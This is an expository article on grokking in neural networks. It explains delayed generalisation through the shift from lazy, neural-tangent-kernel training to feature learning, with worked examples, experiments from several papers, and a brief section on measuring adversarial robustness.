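# Grokking as delayed generalisation: the move from a linear to a feature-learning regime and its link to robustness

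## What is grokking, and what are the linear and feature-learning regimes?

Grokking occurs when a neural network begins to perform well on test data long after it has fitted its training data. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower a loss, which measures the error on a set of training examples. Researchers then check the network on test examples that were not used in training. Usually performance on the two sets improves together, or test performance levels off once the network has fitted the training set. In grokking, test performance stays poor for a long time after that, in some runs for hundreds of times as many steps as the fitting took, and then climbs, sometimes to 100%.

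*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) described and named the effect in small networks that learned arithmetic tables. Some later explanations attribute it to the size of the weights, and others to competition between a memorising and a generalising mechanism inside the network. Another explanation is that the network at first trains almost like a linear model, using the features its random starting weights give it, and only later learns features of its own. In separate experiments, researchers have reported that networks also become resistant to small adversarial changes to their inputs long after test accuracy has stopped rising.

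### Modular addition

Addition modulo 97 works like a clock with 97 hours, so 60 + 50 = 110 wraps round to 13. The addition table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. Power and colleagues trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models), with about 400,000 parameters, on a random part of such a table and tested it on entries they had held back. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 13 comes after 12, and the network could learn the structure only from how the symbols combine.

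They tried about a dozen operations this way. Their best-known curves are for division modulo 97, with half of the table as training data. (Relabelling the nonzero symbols turns this division into subtraction modulo 96.) Training accuracy was close to perfect before 1,000 steps, but test accuracy hardly moved until 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. The size of the gap depends partly on the choice of run. They switched off weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step, and trained ten times longer than usual to show how late generalisation can begin.

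In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, which several later papers copy, on addition modulo 113. They used weight decay and trained on 30% of the 12,769 input pairs. Training accuracy quickly reached 100% while test accuracy stayed low. After around 10,000 steps, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. On one task, multiplying permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that near the lower limit (25–30% of the table), removing a further 1% of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With plenty of data, the training and test curves rise together and there is little or no grokking. On some tables the network never generalised. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorised its training examples, even when trained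 on 95% of the table.

### Delay in accuracy and delay in loss

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Loss, which training lowers, depends on how far each output is from its target. Accuracy can therefore stay flat while the outputs change a lot, or jump while they change smoothly. Definitions of grokking switch between the two measures. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines grokking by low training loss, then describes the arithmetic case using accuracy curves.

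Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, plotted loss and accuracy for a single run of a two-layer network on modular addition. Training accuracy became perfect at about 2,000 epochs (passes through the training set), when the training loss was about 0.06. The test loss didn't fall below 0.06 until 3,000 to 4,000 epochs, when test accuracy rose sharply. So in this run, the delay between the rises in training and test accuracy was the time between the training loss and the test loss reaching about 0.06.

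*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) shows that grokking can occur even in plain linear regression. A "student" weight vector S is trained on random Gaussian inputs to match a "teacher" vector T, and an answer counts as right if its squared error is below a small threshold. With D = S − T, the test loss is the squared length of D, and the training loss is DᵀΣD, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs. Errors in directions where the training inputs happen to vary little therefore add little to the training loss, and training corrects them slowly.

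When there are more training examples than input dimensions, both losses decay to zero, but late in training the test loss is larger than the training loss by a factor of 1/(1 − √λ)², where λ is the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. At λ = 0.9 that factor is about 380. The training loss therefore drops below the threshold long before the test loss does, and test accuracy rises late even though the model has no features to learn. The paper notes that "nothing particularly interesting is happening at this threshold". Kumar and colleagues found the same weakness in another teacher–student task, where moving the threshold could make grokking appear or disappear in a single run whose training and test losses had tracked each other throughout.

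A late jump in accuracy is therefore not evidence of feature learning by itself. This objection applies less to modular arithmetic than to the regression tasks, because the network's answer is the symbol with the largest output and nobody has to choose a threshold. In the division run of Power and colleagues, the test loss also rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before falling, which would not happen if the training and test losses both fell steadily. Kumar and colleagues use "grokking in loss" only for runs where the training loss falls at first, the test loss does not, and the test loss falls later. They treat this as a stronger condition than a late jump in accuracy.

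### The MNIST recipe

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 60,000 training images of 28 × 28 grey pixels. Networks normally learn it without any delay. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, made them grok it with two changes. They cut the training set to 1,000 random images, and they multiplied all the starting weights by a constant s greater than 1. (Their own letter for this constant is α, which elsewhere usually stands for the output scale, a multiplier on the network's output.)

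The rest of the setup is ordinary. The network has three layers of weights and 200 units in each hidden layer, with ReLU activations, which leave positive numbers unchanged and set negative ones to zero. The loss is the squared error between the network's output and a vector with a 1 in the correct digit's position and 0 elsewhere. The optimiser is AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent that includes weight decay. The network fits its 1,000 training images quickly, and test accuracy improves much later.

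An earlier paper by an overlapping group, *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), already described this set-up in an appendix. It counted an MNIST run as a success at 60% validation accuracy instead of its usual 95%, so a late rise on MNIST need not reach near-perfect accuracy. Among later papers, *Deep Grokking* (2024) used s = 8 with hidden layers of 400 units, weight decay of 0.01 and 100,000 steps. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) used s = 6 for its grokking runs and s = 1 for the comparison runs without grokking. The set-up is artificial, as Liu and colleagues admit, but it lets experimenters adjust the delay on a task with real images.

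Weight decay also affects how long a network takes to generalise. In addition to the usual step that lowers the loss, AdamW multiplies every weight by 1 − ηγ, where η is the learning rate and γ the weight decay. With η = 0.001 and γ = 1, the values in the addition run of Nanda and colleagues, the factor is 0.999, and a weight with no gradient from the loss would halve in about 700 steps. Liu and colleagues found that the time to generalise is proportional to 1/γ. This held over roughly two orders of magnitude for modular addition, and on MNIST (with s = 9) for γ between about 0.1 and 1. Below that range, the MNIST networks generalised sooner than the rule predicts.

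Grokking does not always need weight decay. The million-step division run used none, and Kumar and colleagues got two-layer networks to grok modular addition with plain gradient descent. But Nanda and colleagues' transformers never grokked without weight decay or some other regularisation.

### The linear regime and the neural tangent kernel

Let f(w, x) be the output of a network with weights w on the input x, and let w₀ be the starting weights. Close to w₀, a first-order expansion gives

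f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀),

where ∇f is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is linear in w. It can still be a very crooked function of x. But its features, which are the entries of ∇f(w₀, x), depend on the starting weights alone, and training only decides how much of each to use.

This approximation holds for every smooth network in its first few training steps. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) called the less expected case, in which the network and its linearised version stay close until training stops, "lazy training". This case is also known as the "lazy regime", "kernel regime" or "linear regime".

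The standard way to tell whether a network is in it comes from Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) of two inputs x and x′ is the inner product of their gradients:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(w, x) · ∇f(w, x′).

It measures how much a training step on x′ moves the output at x. For a loss of half the summed squared errors, and very small steps, the output at any input x changes at the rate

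df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ),

where the sum runs over the training examples xᵢ with their labels yᵢ. If K never changes, this is a linear differential equation with a known solution. The training error splits into components along the eigenvectors of K, and each component shrinks exponentially at a rate equal to its eigenvalue. Labels that line up with the leading eigenvectors are then quick to fit, and the rest are slow. Jacot and colleagues proved that K does stay constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. In a finite network it drifts.

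Models with only two parameters can illustrate both a fixed kernel and a changing one. The first example is f(x) = ax + bx². Its gradient with respect to (a, b) is (x, x²), so its kernel is K(x, x′) = xx′ + x²x′². This kernel doesn't depend on a or b, so training cannot change it.

Now take f(x) = abx, a one-dimensional case of the model that *Get rich quick* (2024) solves exactly. The gradient is (bx, ax), so K(x, x′) = (a² + b²)xx′, which changes whenever a² + b² does. Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with label 1. Gradient descent in very small steps follows

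da/dt = b(1 − ab), db/dt = a(1 − ab).

Multiply the left equation by a and the right one by b, subtract, and the result is zero, so a² − b² keeps its starting value throughout. At the end ab = 1. Since (a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4(ab)², the kernel factor a² + b² must finish at √((a₀² − b₀²)² + 4), where a₀ and b₀ are the starting values. Three starting points give very different results:

| Start (a, b) | Output at x = 1 | a² + b² at the start | a² + b² at the end |
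|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 0 | 100 | 100.02 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 |
| (10, 10) | 100 | 200 | 2 |

Two runs use the same model and data and differ only in their starting weights. The kernel changes by 0.02% when the weights start at (10, 0), so the model is linear for practical purposes, but the kernel grows a hundredfold when they start at (0.1, 0.1).

In the feature-learning regime, or rich regime, the features, and with them the kernel, change during training to suit the task. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) defines training as lazy if the NTK is constant and rich if it is not. Taken literally, this definition makes every finite network rich. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, point out that the size of the change is what matters in practice. They measure it by how far the correlations between a layer's outputs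 on different inputs shift over an interval, and by how many of the layer's ReLU units switch on or off.

The phrase "fixed features" can also mislead, because it is the kernel that stays fixed in the linear regime. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) finds that whole hidden layers evolve in the lazy regime, even as the width goes to infinity, though each neuron barely moves. It presents this as contrary to earlier belief, including that of Jacot and colleagues, whose own paper already remarks that the individual changes shrink with width but the collective change does not.

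The regime affects test performance because it influences which solution training reaches when many solutions fit the data, an effect known as implicit bias. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (2020) shows this in a simple two-layer linear model. Large starting weights favour the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, while very small ones favour the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to have few nonzero coefficients. No fixed kernel has this bias towards the smallest sum of absolute values.

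Neither bias is better for every task. Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks for images performed worse as they became lazy. In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019) also found that convolutional networks did worse in the lazy regime, but that fully connected networks generally did better there.

### What pushes a network towards the linear regime

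Chizat and colleagues give a single criterion for squared error. Let f(w₀) be the network's starting outputs, y the labels, and Df and D²f the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Training is close to linear if

κ = ‖f(w₀) − y‖ · ‖D²f(w₀)‖ / ‖Df(w₀)‖²

is much smaller than 1. The first factor is the distance the outputs have to travel. The second says how fast the features change as the weights move. The denominator is large when a tiny movement of the weights is enough to shift the outputs. A small κ guarantees near-linear training, though training can be near-linear without it. Four common ways into the linear regime follow from it:

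- Width. In a two-layer network with m hidden units and an output normalised by 1/√m, κ shrinks roughly as 1/√m. The normalisation is essential. With 1/m in its place the bound on κ no longer goes to zero, and even an infinitely wide network can go on learning features.
- Large initial weights. In a ReLU network with q layers and no bias terms, multiplying the weights by s multiplies the output by s to the power q. For the three-layer MNIST network with s = 6 that is a factor of 216.
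- Large output scale α. If the network's output carries a factor α, κ falls as 1/α, as long as the starting output stays bounded. Kumar and colleagues make sure of this by training α(f(w, x) − f(w₀, x)), which is zero at the start, and they divide the learning rate by α² to keep the early pace of training the same.
- Small labels. If the starting output is zero, κ is proportional to the size of the labels. The outputs have less far to go, so the weights hardly need to move.

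Large starting weights may not keep training linear if the starting output is also large. In the model f(x) = abx with the single example above, κ is |ab − 1|/(a² + b²). It equals 0.01 at (10, 0) and 49.5 at (0.1, 0.1), in line with the table. At (10, 10) the weights are large, but the starting output is 100 and the label is 1, so κ is about 0.5 and the kernel shrinks to a hundredth of its starting size. The MNIST recipe increases the starting outputs along with the weights and does not subtract them. A large s therefore does not guarantee that a network starts deep in the linear regime, and how linear its early training is has to be measured.

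Geiger and colleagues found that the output scale α separating the two regimes falls as one over the square root of the width, so a wider network needs a smaller α to learn features. They also found that a network on the feature-learning side of the boundary still trains linearly at first, for a time proportional to α times the square root of the width, before it starts to learn features.

### Accuracy under attack

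Clean test accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy at ε is the share that it classifies correctly even when an attacker, trying to cause errors, may add any perturbation δ of size up to ε to each input x. Size often means the largest change to any single pixel (the L∞ norm) and sometimes the Euclidean length of δ (the L2 norm), so an adversarial accuracy figure means little without ε and the norm. Adversarial accuracy equals clean accuracy at ε = 0 and can only stay level or fall as ε grows.

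Nobody can try every δ, so researchers run an attack and count the inputs that survive. The usual choice is projected gradient descent (PGD). Under a per-pixel limit it goes as follows:

1. Start from x, or from a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel, and move every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit (this is the projection).
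4. Repeat, typically for some tens of steps.

PGD can miss harmful perturbations that exist, so it gives only an upper bound on the true adversarial accuracy. This bound can be very loose when a network's outputs are so confident that the loss around x is almost flat, because the gradients then carry little usable information and PGD may fail where another method would succeed. AutoAttack is a fixed suite of four attacks meant to catch such cases. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and one uses random search without gradients. AutoAttack counts an input as robust only if all four attacks fail.

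Resistance to perturbations and accuracy on clean data are separate properties, as a small linear classifier shows. Suppose that images have 784 pixels, that the first pixel is +1 or −1 according to the class, and that the other 783 are always 0. The classifier answers with the sign of

f(x) = x₁ + c(x₂ + … + x₇₈₄),

with c zero or positive. Its clean accuracy is 100% whatever c is. An attacker who may change each pixel by ε can shift f by ε(1 + 783c), and the answer flips once that exceeds 1. With c = 0 this takes an ε above 1. With c = 0.05 an ε of 0.025 is enough.

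Plain gradient descent on these images would leave c wherever it started, because pixels that are always 0 contribute nothing to the gradient, but weight decay would shrink it. If the loss keeps the weight on the first pixel near 1, adversarial accuracy at ε = 0.1 jumps from 0 to 100% when c drops below about 0.0115, while clean accuracy stays at 100%.

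## How can a late move from the linear regime to feature learning delay generalisation?

When a network starts training in the linear regime, its weights can move only along linear combinations of the initial gradients ∇f(w₀, xᵢ), one for each training example xᵢ. With squared error, gradient descent then approaches the solution of kernel regression with the initial neural tangent kernel (NTK). Kernel regression predicts a new input's label from a weighted sum of its kernel values with the training inputs. If the initial features don't suit the task, this method can fit the training set and still do badly on test data.

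Kumar and colleagues proposed that this linear stage is the memorising stage of grokking. As the weights move, the linear approximation gets worse and the network slowly learns features. If those features suit the task, the test loss falls, long after the training loss became low. Without weight decay, the gradient vanishes once the training error reaches zero, so some training error must remain after the early fit to drive feature learning, which is why Kumar and colleagues describe that fit as imperfect.

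### A two-layer network that groks

Their main example is a regression task that is simple enough to analyse by hand. Each input x has D coordinates, which are independent normal variables with variance 1/D, so x has length close to 1. The target is

y(x) = ½(β · x)²,

where β is a fixed vector. The target depends on the input only through its component along β. The network has N hidden units with weight vectors w₁ to w_N:

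f(w, x) = (α/N) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ · x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h².

Here α is the output scale and ε controls how strongly the activation curves. The last layer only averages the hidden units. Kumar and colleagues kept this layer fixed to shorten the algebra, but found that the network groks in the same way when the layer is trainable. They trained with plain gradient descent and no weight decay.

Let w̄ be the average of the vectors wᵢ, and let M be the average of the D × D matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ. Expanding φ gives

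f(x) = α w̄ · x + (αε/2) xᵀMx.

The network therefore computes a linear function plus a quadratic one, however many hidden units it has. To match the target, it must remove the linear part and align the quadratic part with β.

### The starting kernel

The gradient of f with respect to wᵢ is (α/N)(1 + ε wᵢ · x)x. Taking inner products and summing over the hidden units gives the NTK. Apart from a constant factor α²/N, which can be absorbed into the learning rate, it is

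K(x, x′) = (x · x′)[1 + ε w̄ · (x + x′) + ε² xᵀMx′].

This kernel changes during training only through w̄ and M. In a very wide network with standard random weights, w̄ starts near zero and M near the identity matrix, so the starting kernel is

K₀(x, x′) = x · x′ + ε²(x · x′)².

The eigenfunctions of the kernel K₀ are the functions g for which averaging K₀(x, x′)g(x) over random inputs x gives λg(x′). The eigenvalue λ determines how quickly a fixed kernel learns g and roughly how many examples it needs.

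For a single coordinate, g(x) = xᵢ, the average of (x · x′)xᵢ is xᵢ′/D, because only the term containing xᵢ² has a nonzero average. The squared part of the kernel contributes nothing, because odd powers average to zero. Linear functions therefore have eigenvalue 1/D.

Now take g(x) = xᵢxⱼ for two different coordinates. The expansion of (x · x′)² contains the term 2xᵢxⱼxᵢ′xⱼ′. Multiplying this term by g(x) and averaging over x gives 2xᵢ′xⱼ′/D², because the average of xᵢ²xⱼ² is 1/D². The kernel includes a factor of ε², so the eigenvalue is 2ε²/D². Kumar and colleagues derive this value in their appendix but print 2ε/D² in their main text. The two agree only at ε = 1.

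The squared length |x|² is easier for the kernel to learn than the other quadratic functions because its eigenvalue, (ε²/D)(1 + 2/D), is larger than theirs by a factor of about D/2. The target splits into a multiple of |x|² and a remainder that depends on the direction of x. A fixed kernel can learn the first part from a number of examples proportional to D, but it needs a number proportional to D² to learn the remainder.

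### How many examples each regime needs

Kumar and colleagues use the rule that kernel regression learns an eigenfunction once the number of training examples P is around 1/λ. For D = 100 and ε = 0.5, the linear functions have λ = 0.01 and the hard quadratic ones have λ = 2 × 0.25/10,000 = 0.00005. A network that keeps its starting kernel would therefore need about 20,000 examples to learn the target. (With the eigenvalue printed in the main text the figure would be 10,000.)

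This is only a scaling estimate. The kernel's features span 100 linear and 5,050 quadratic functions, and the labels contain no noise, so 5,150 examples in general position would determine the target exactly. But the number of examples needed grows as D² by either calculation.

A network that learns features needs far fewer examples because it only has to estimate the D numbers in β. According to earlier theory for networks of this kind, which Kumar and colleagues cite, it needs on the order of D examples, or D log D if each example is used for a single step. With D = 100, that means hundreds of examples, up to constant factors. For a target of degree k, a network in the linear regime needs on the order of Dᵏ examples instead.

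At intermediate dataset sizes, the network's starting features can't generalise but learned features can, so grokking is possible if the network learns its features late.

### The test loss in three parts

Because the inputs are Gaussian, the expected squared error on new inputs can be written exactly as

L = ¼(|β|²/D − αε Tr M/D)² + (1/2D²)‖αεM − ββᵀ‖² + α²|w̄|²/D,

where Tr M is the sum of the diagonal entries of M and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. Kumar and colleagues call the three terms the variance error, the misalignment error and the power in linear modes. The variance error is zero if the quadratic part has the right overall size. The misalignment error is zero only if it also points along β. The last term penalises any linear part, since the target has none.

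If |β|² = D, so that β · x has variance 1, a network that outputs zero everywhere has a loss of 0.25 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.75. All three terms are zero when w̄ = 0 and αεM = ββᵀ. Kumar and colleagues subtract the network's starting output in their experiments, so M has to reach its starting value plus ββᵀ/(αε).

Early in a grokking run the linear term grows because the kernel's eigenvalues make it learn linear functions 200 times faster than the hard quadratic ones at D = 100 and ε = 0.5. The target has no linear part, but a linear function can still fit a small training set by coincidence. With 120 examples in 100 dimensions, an ordinary least-squares linear fit would remove about five-sixths of the training error, because 100 coefficients can match most of the variation in 120 numbers. On new inputs that fit would raise the loss from 0.75 to more than 4. A network need not reach this solution,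 but moving towards it lowers the training loss and raises the test loss.

The variance error should fall next, since it depends largely on |x|², which the kernel learns fairly quickly. The misalignment error barely changes at first. In the run that Kumar and colleagues analyse, the network begins to align with β after about 1,000 to 2,000 epochs. The misalignment error then falls, and so does the test loss. The linear part also shrinks, because the quadratic part now accounts for the labels.

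Alignment makes further alignment faster. If M has grown by m along the direction of β, the kernel's strength on the function (β · x)² rises from 2ε²/D² to (2 + 3m)ε²/D², ignoring a small part that goes to |x|². At the perfect solution, m is D/(αε), which is 200 when D = 100, ε = 0.5 and α = 1. The kernel's strength on this function then rises about 300 times, from 0.00005 to about 0.015, which is more than its strength on linear functions.

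With α = 16, the network reaches the same target at m = 12.5, and the kernel becomes only about 20 times stronger. A larger output scale lets smaller weight changes produce the same output, so the kernel stays closer to its starting form. The network can then eliminate the remaining training error by adjusting thousands of quadratic functions unrelated to β. In the limit of infinite α, it never learns the direction, and its final test loss is that of kernel regression.

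### The three conditions

From this example Kumar and colleagues draw three conditions for grokking:

- The leading eigenvectors of the starting NTK don't match the labels.
- The dataset is large enough for the network to generalise eventually, but not so large that training and test loss fall together.
- The network starts in the linear regime, so that it doesn't learn features immediately.

To measure the first condition on any task, they use the kernel-task alignment

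A = yᵀK₀y / (‖K₀‖ |y|²),

where y is the vector of labels, K₀ is the matrix of starting kernel values on the test inputs, and ‖K₀‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If y is the eigenvector with eigenvalue λⱼ, then A is λⱼ divided by the square root of the sum of all the squared eigenvalues. Labels along a leading eigenvector score high and labels along a trailing one score close to zero. In their polynomial example A rises during training but stays between about 0.01 and 0.02, so its absolute size says little and its change says more.

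The first and third conditions work against each other. Near the linear regime, the squared distance the weights move to fit the training labels is about yᵀK₀⁻¹y. For a label pattern along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, this is |y|²/λ, so the weights have to move far to fit a badly aligned task, which tends to break the linear approximation. A network can stay linear for a while on a hard task only if something else, such as a large α, keeps its features from changing quickly.

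For the second condition, Kumar and colleagues trained the polynomial network on 50, 120 and 500 examples. With 50 examples, the linear term rose and stayed high, and the network ended with a worse test loss than it started with. With 120, the term rose and then fell, and the network grokked. With 500, the term stayed low and the test loss followed the training loss.

In *Asymptotic Dynamics for Delayed Feature Learning in a Toy Model* (2024), the same group (Bordelon, Kumar and colleagues) calculated the effect of dataset size by letting D and P grow together at a fixed ratio γ = P/D. For large γ, the difference between test and training loss is, to leading order, α/γ times a quantity that accumulates over training. The difference vanishes as γ goes to infinity, when every step in effect uses fresh data. They checked these predictions against networks with two hidden units, D = 3,500 and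 γ of 15, 20 and 30. At γ = 15 there are 52,500 examples, far fewer than D² (over 12 million), so these networks were well inside the range where only feature learning can succeed.

A dataset of intermediate size can also delay good test accuracy after the model has learned the useful feature. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a model with one useful feature and many nuisance directions. Near the point where the model has just enough freedom to fit its training set, leftover contributions from the nuisance directions can keep test accuracy low even when the coefficient on the useful feature is close to its correct value. Kumar and colleagues' account is therefore not the only one that predicts a dependence on dataset size.

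### Changing α and ε

The most direct test is to change only α. Kumar and colleagues varied it from 1/32 to 16 in the polynomial task, dividing the learning rate by α². As α increased, the delay between the fall in training loss and the fall in test loss grew. At small α there was no delay, and the final test loss was lower.

They then varied ε from 1/4 to 4, and the delay shrank from long at small ε to almost none at large ε. The networks with small ε reached a lower final test loss, even though their starting kernels suited the task worse. Kumar and colleagues explain that poor starting features force the network to learn better ones. Across a grid of α and ε values, the delay was longest, at up to about 6,000 epochs, for networks with large α and low alignment.

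The ε results are harder to interpret than the α results because ε sets both the alignment and the pace of feature learning. Bordelon and colleagues found that with small α and plenty of data, both the training and test losses begin to fall at a time of about (2/3ε) ln(1/αA₀), where A₀ is the network's initial overlap with β. Halving ε doubles the factor in front of the logarithm. So a network with small ε may generalise late because its kernel is misaligned, because it learns features slowly, or both. In their set-up, small α removes the gap between the two losses by making them fall together, but the formula shows that this happens only after a wait, so training is not fast.

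### Choosing labels from the kernel

A cleaner way to change the alignment is to replace the labels while keeping the network and inputs the same. Kumar and colleagues computed the NTK matrix on Gaussian inputs at the start of training and used one of its eigenvectors as the labels. They numbered the eigenvectors in decreasing order of eigenvalue.

The training and test losses fell together when the labels were the 1st eigenvector. The network grokked with the 70th, and it fitted the training set but never generalised with the 100th. Neither α nor ε changed between the runs, so the result supports the first condition more strongly than the ε sweep does. But the labels are artificial, and an eigenvector far down the list may contain little that any network could learn from a finite sample.

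For a fixed eigenvector, increasing the dataset size changed the outcome from failure to grokking, and then to ordinary learning. But Kumar and colleagues argue that if the eigenvector's index rises with the dataset size, this network cannot learn some of these tasks with any amount of data.

They also changed the alignment in the polynomial task by mixing the random starting weights with those of the final solution, which they could compute. Mixing in 20% of the solution was enough to remove the early rise in test loss. This fits their account, though a network that starts partway to the answer also has less to learn.

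### Removing grokking on other tasks

Kumar and colleagues next varied α on tasks from earlier papers. The delay grew with α in every case, and they report that it disappeared when α was small.

| Task | Network | Training | Values of α plotted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial regression | Two layers, last layer fixed | Plain gradient descent | 1/32 to 16 |
| Addition modulo 23 | Two layers, 100 hidden units | Plain gradient descent | 0.5 to 2 |
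| MNIST | Fully connected, large starting weights | Recipe of Liu and colleagues | 0.001 to 0.5 |
| Modular addition | One-layer transformer | AdamW | 0.15 to 0.5 |
| Student–teacher regression | Two hidden layers of 100 units | AdamW | 0.1 to 3 |

On MNIST, they kept the enlarged starting weights that Liu and colleagues had used to produce grokking and removed the delay by lowering α alone. Their caption gives α = 0.0001 as the value at which the delay disappears, but the plot's legend doesn't include that value. If large weights delayed generalisation only because generalising solutions have small weights, lowering α should not help, at least on the simplest version of that idea.

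In a related test on the polynomial task, they multiplied the starting weights by σ and found that a larger σ lengthened the delay, just as a larger α did. In a two-layer network with both layers trainable, the output grows as σ²α. When they varied σ and α but held σ²α fixed, the learning curves stayed roughly the same, even as σ ranged from 1/4 to 2. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the common factor as the ratio of the starting weights to the size of the target.

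The early stage of training on MNIST doesn't look like the fixed-kernel stage of the polynomial example. *Two Speeds of Learning* repeated the original MNIST recipe and, at intervals during training, fitted a separate regularised linear classifier to the network's last hidden layer. This classifier's accuracy fell before the late rise in the network's test accuracy. In a strictly linear regime the features would stay as useful as they were at the start, but here training first made them worse. Changing α may still control the delay.

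The student–teacher result is weaker still. The student and teacher networks each have five inputs and five outputs, and an answer counts as right if it is within 0.001 of the teacher's. As mentioned earlier, grokking in this task depends on the choice of threshold, so lowering α removes a delay in accuracy but not a delay in loss.

### The transformer experiment

The transformer result matters most for judging how widely the account applies, because it uses the architecture and optimiser of the best-known grokking experiments. Kumar and colleagues used Nanda and colleagues' set-up, with AdamW and cross-entropy loss (the usual classification loss, which penalises low probability on the right answer). The test loss fell long after the training loss at α = 0.5, but there was no such delay at α = 0.15.

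Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, argue that the experiment changed more than α. Dividing the learning rate by α² makes sense for squared error and plain gradient descent, where the gradient grows roughly as α². AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so the factor α largely cancels and the correction is unnecessary. Applying it makes the steps much larger at small α. At α = 0.15 the learning rate is 44 times its base value, compared with 4 times at α = 0.5. Weight decay per step is proportional to the learning rate, so it increases by the same factors. Larger steps and stronger decay each shorten grokking on their own.

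Singh and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. When they divided the learning rate by α², networks with larger α generalised later, as Kumar and colleagues had reported. The trend reversed when they fixed the learning rate at 0.001. They attribute the reversal to the cross-entropy loss, because multiplying the outputs by α makes the predicted probabilities sharper, which affects training whether or not the network is in the linear regime.

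The same problem may affect another transformer experiment. Kumar and colleagues found a long delay with α = 0.5 and weight decay 1. Raising the weight decay to 5 removed the delay, and then raising α to 1.4 brought it back. They interpret this as weight decay pushing the network out of the linear regime and α keeping it in. But if these runs also divided the learning rate by α², the decay per step was 4, then 20, then about 2.6 times the base learning rate, and one would expect the same results from these changes in decay alone.

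There is also direct evidence that the transformer leaves the linear regime early. Kumar and colleagues trained a linearised copy alongside the network, and the two losses separated quickly, which they attribute to weight decay. The network still grokked, so they conclude that the move from linear training to feature learning is sufficient for grokking but not necessary. The transformer experiment therefore shows that the delay depends on the training settings, but it can't establish that a late exit from the linear regime causes the delay. This objection does not apply to the polynomial task, where the learning-rate rule is the right one.

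### Grokking while the weights grow

In some earlier explanations of grokking, a network first finds a memorising solution with large weights and then moves to a generalising one with smaller weights, usually because of weight decay. Kumar and colleagues looked for a case where this could not be happening.

A two-layer network with 100 hidden units learned addition modulo 23 from 90% of the 529 possible pairs. Its input had 46 entries, with a 1 marking each of the two numbers and 0 everywhere else. Training used squared error, plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 100, and no weight decay. The network grokked while the total norm of its weights rose from roughly 150 to roughly 350. Other moduli between 13 and 31 gave the same pattern.

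The weight norm also rose in the polynomial task, from roughly 300 to 1,000. The sum of the squared weights is N times Tr M. With the starting output subtracted, M must increase by ββᵀ/(αε) to reach zero test loss, and this term has a positive trace. The generalising solution therefore has a larger weight norm than the starting point for any positive α and ε.

Grokking occurs in these runs without weight decay or a falling weight norm, so neither is necessary for it. The runs also use plain gradient descent, so instabilities of adaptive optimisers such as AdamW can't be a general explanation. Weight decay may still matter in runs that use it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it helps by forcing the kernel to change, since a penalty on every weight disturbs the particular combination of weight changes that keeps the kernel constant.

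In support, they point out that the kernel should change at a rate proportional to the weight decay, which would explain why the time to generalise is inversely proportional to the weight decay. This is weak evidence for feature learning, because linear models, whose features can't change, can have the same dependence, as Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) note in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*.

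### Limits of the account

Kumar and colleagues say they have no sharp formula for the dataset size or the training time at which memorisation gives way to grokking. The later calculation by Bordelon and colleagues makes some progress towards one, but only for this model and with a large ratio of examples to dimensions. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proves that a wider class of networks moves sharply from a kernel solution to a better one, but it assumes large starting weights and a little weight decay.

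Kumar and colleagues also say that training with adaptive optimisers is poorly understood, and they call their own discussion of it speculative. In their experiments, weight decay and adaptive optimisers are neither necessary nor sufficient for grokking. But nearly all earlier examples of grokking used both, and Kumar and colleagues accept that both may amplify it.

The quadratic target is less of a restriction. The polynomial network still grokked on higher-degree polynomial targets, with the activation adjusted to match, and on targets that depended on two or three directions instead of one. In all these cases the starting kernel favours functions that don't help, and the network has to find a few useful directions among many. Whether modular addition in a transformer works the same way depends partly on whether the features there change late or, as some NTK measurements suggest, well before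 test accuracy rises.

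## What has been proved about the move between regimes?

Kumar and colleagues supported their account with experiments and with calculations on one small network. Other groups have proved, for several kinds of network, that training first fits the data with one kind of solution and later reaches a different kind. Not all of these theorems start from the linear regime. The late change also has different causes in different theorems, including weight decay, the ordinary gradient of the loss, and random noise.

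### Large starting weights with a little weight decay

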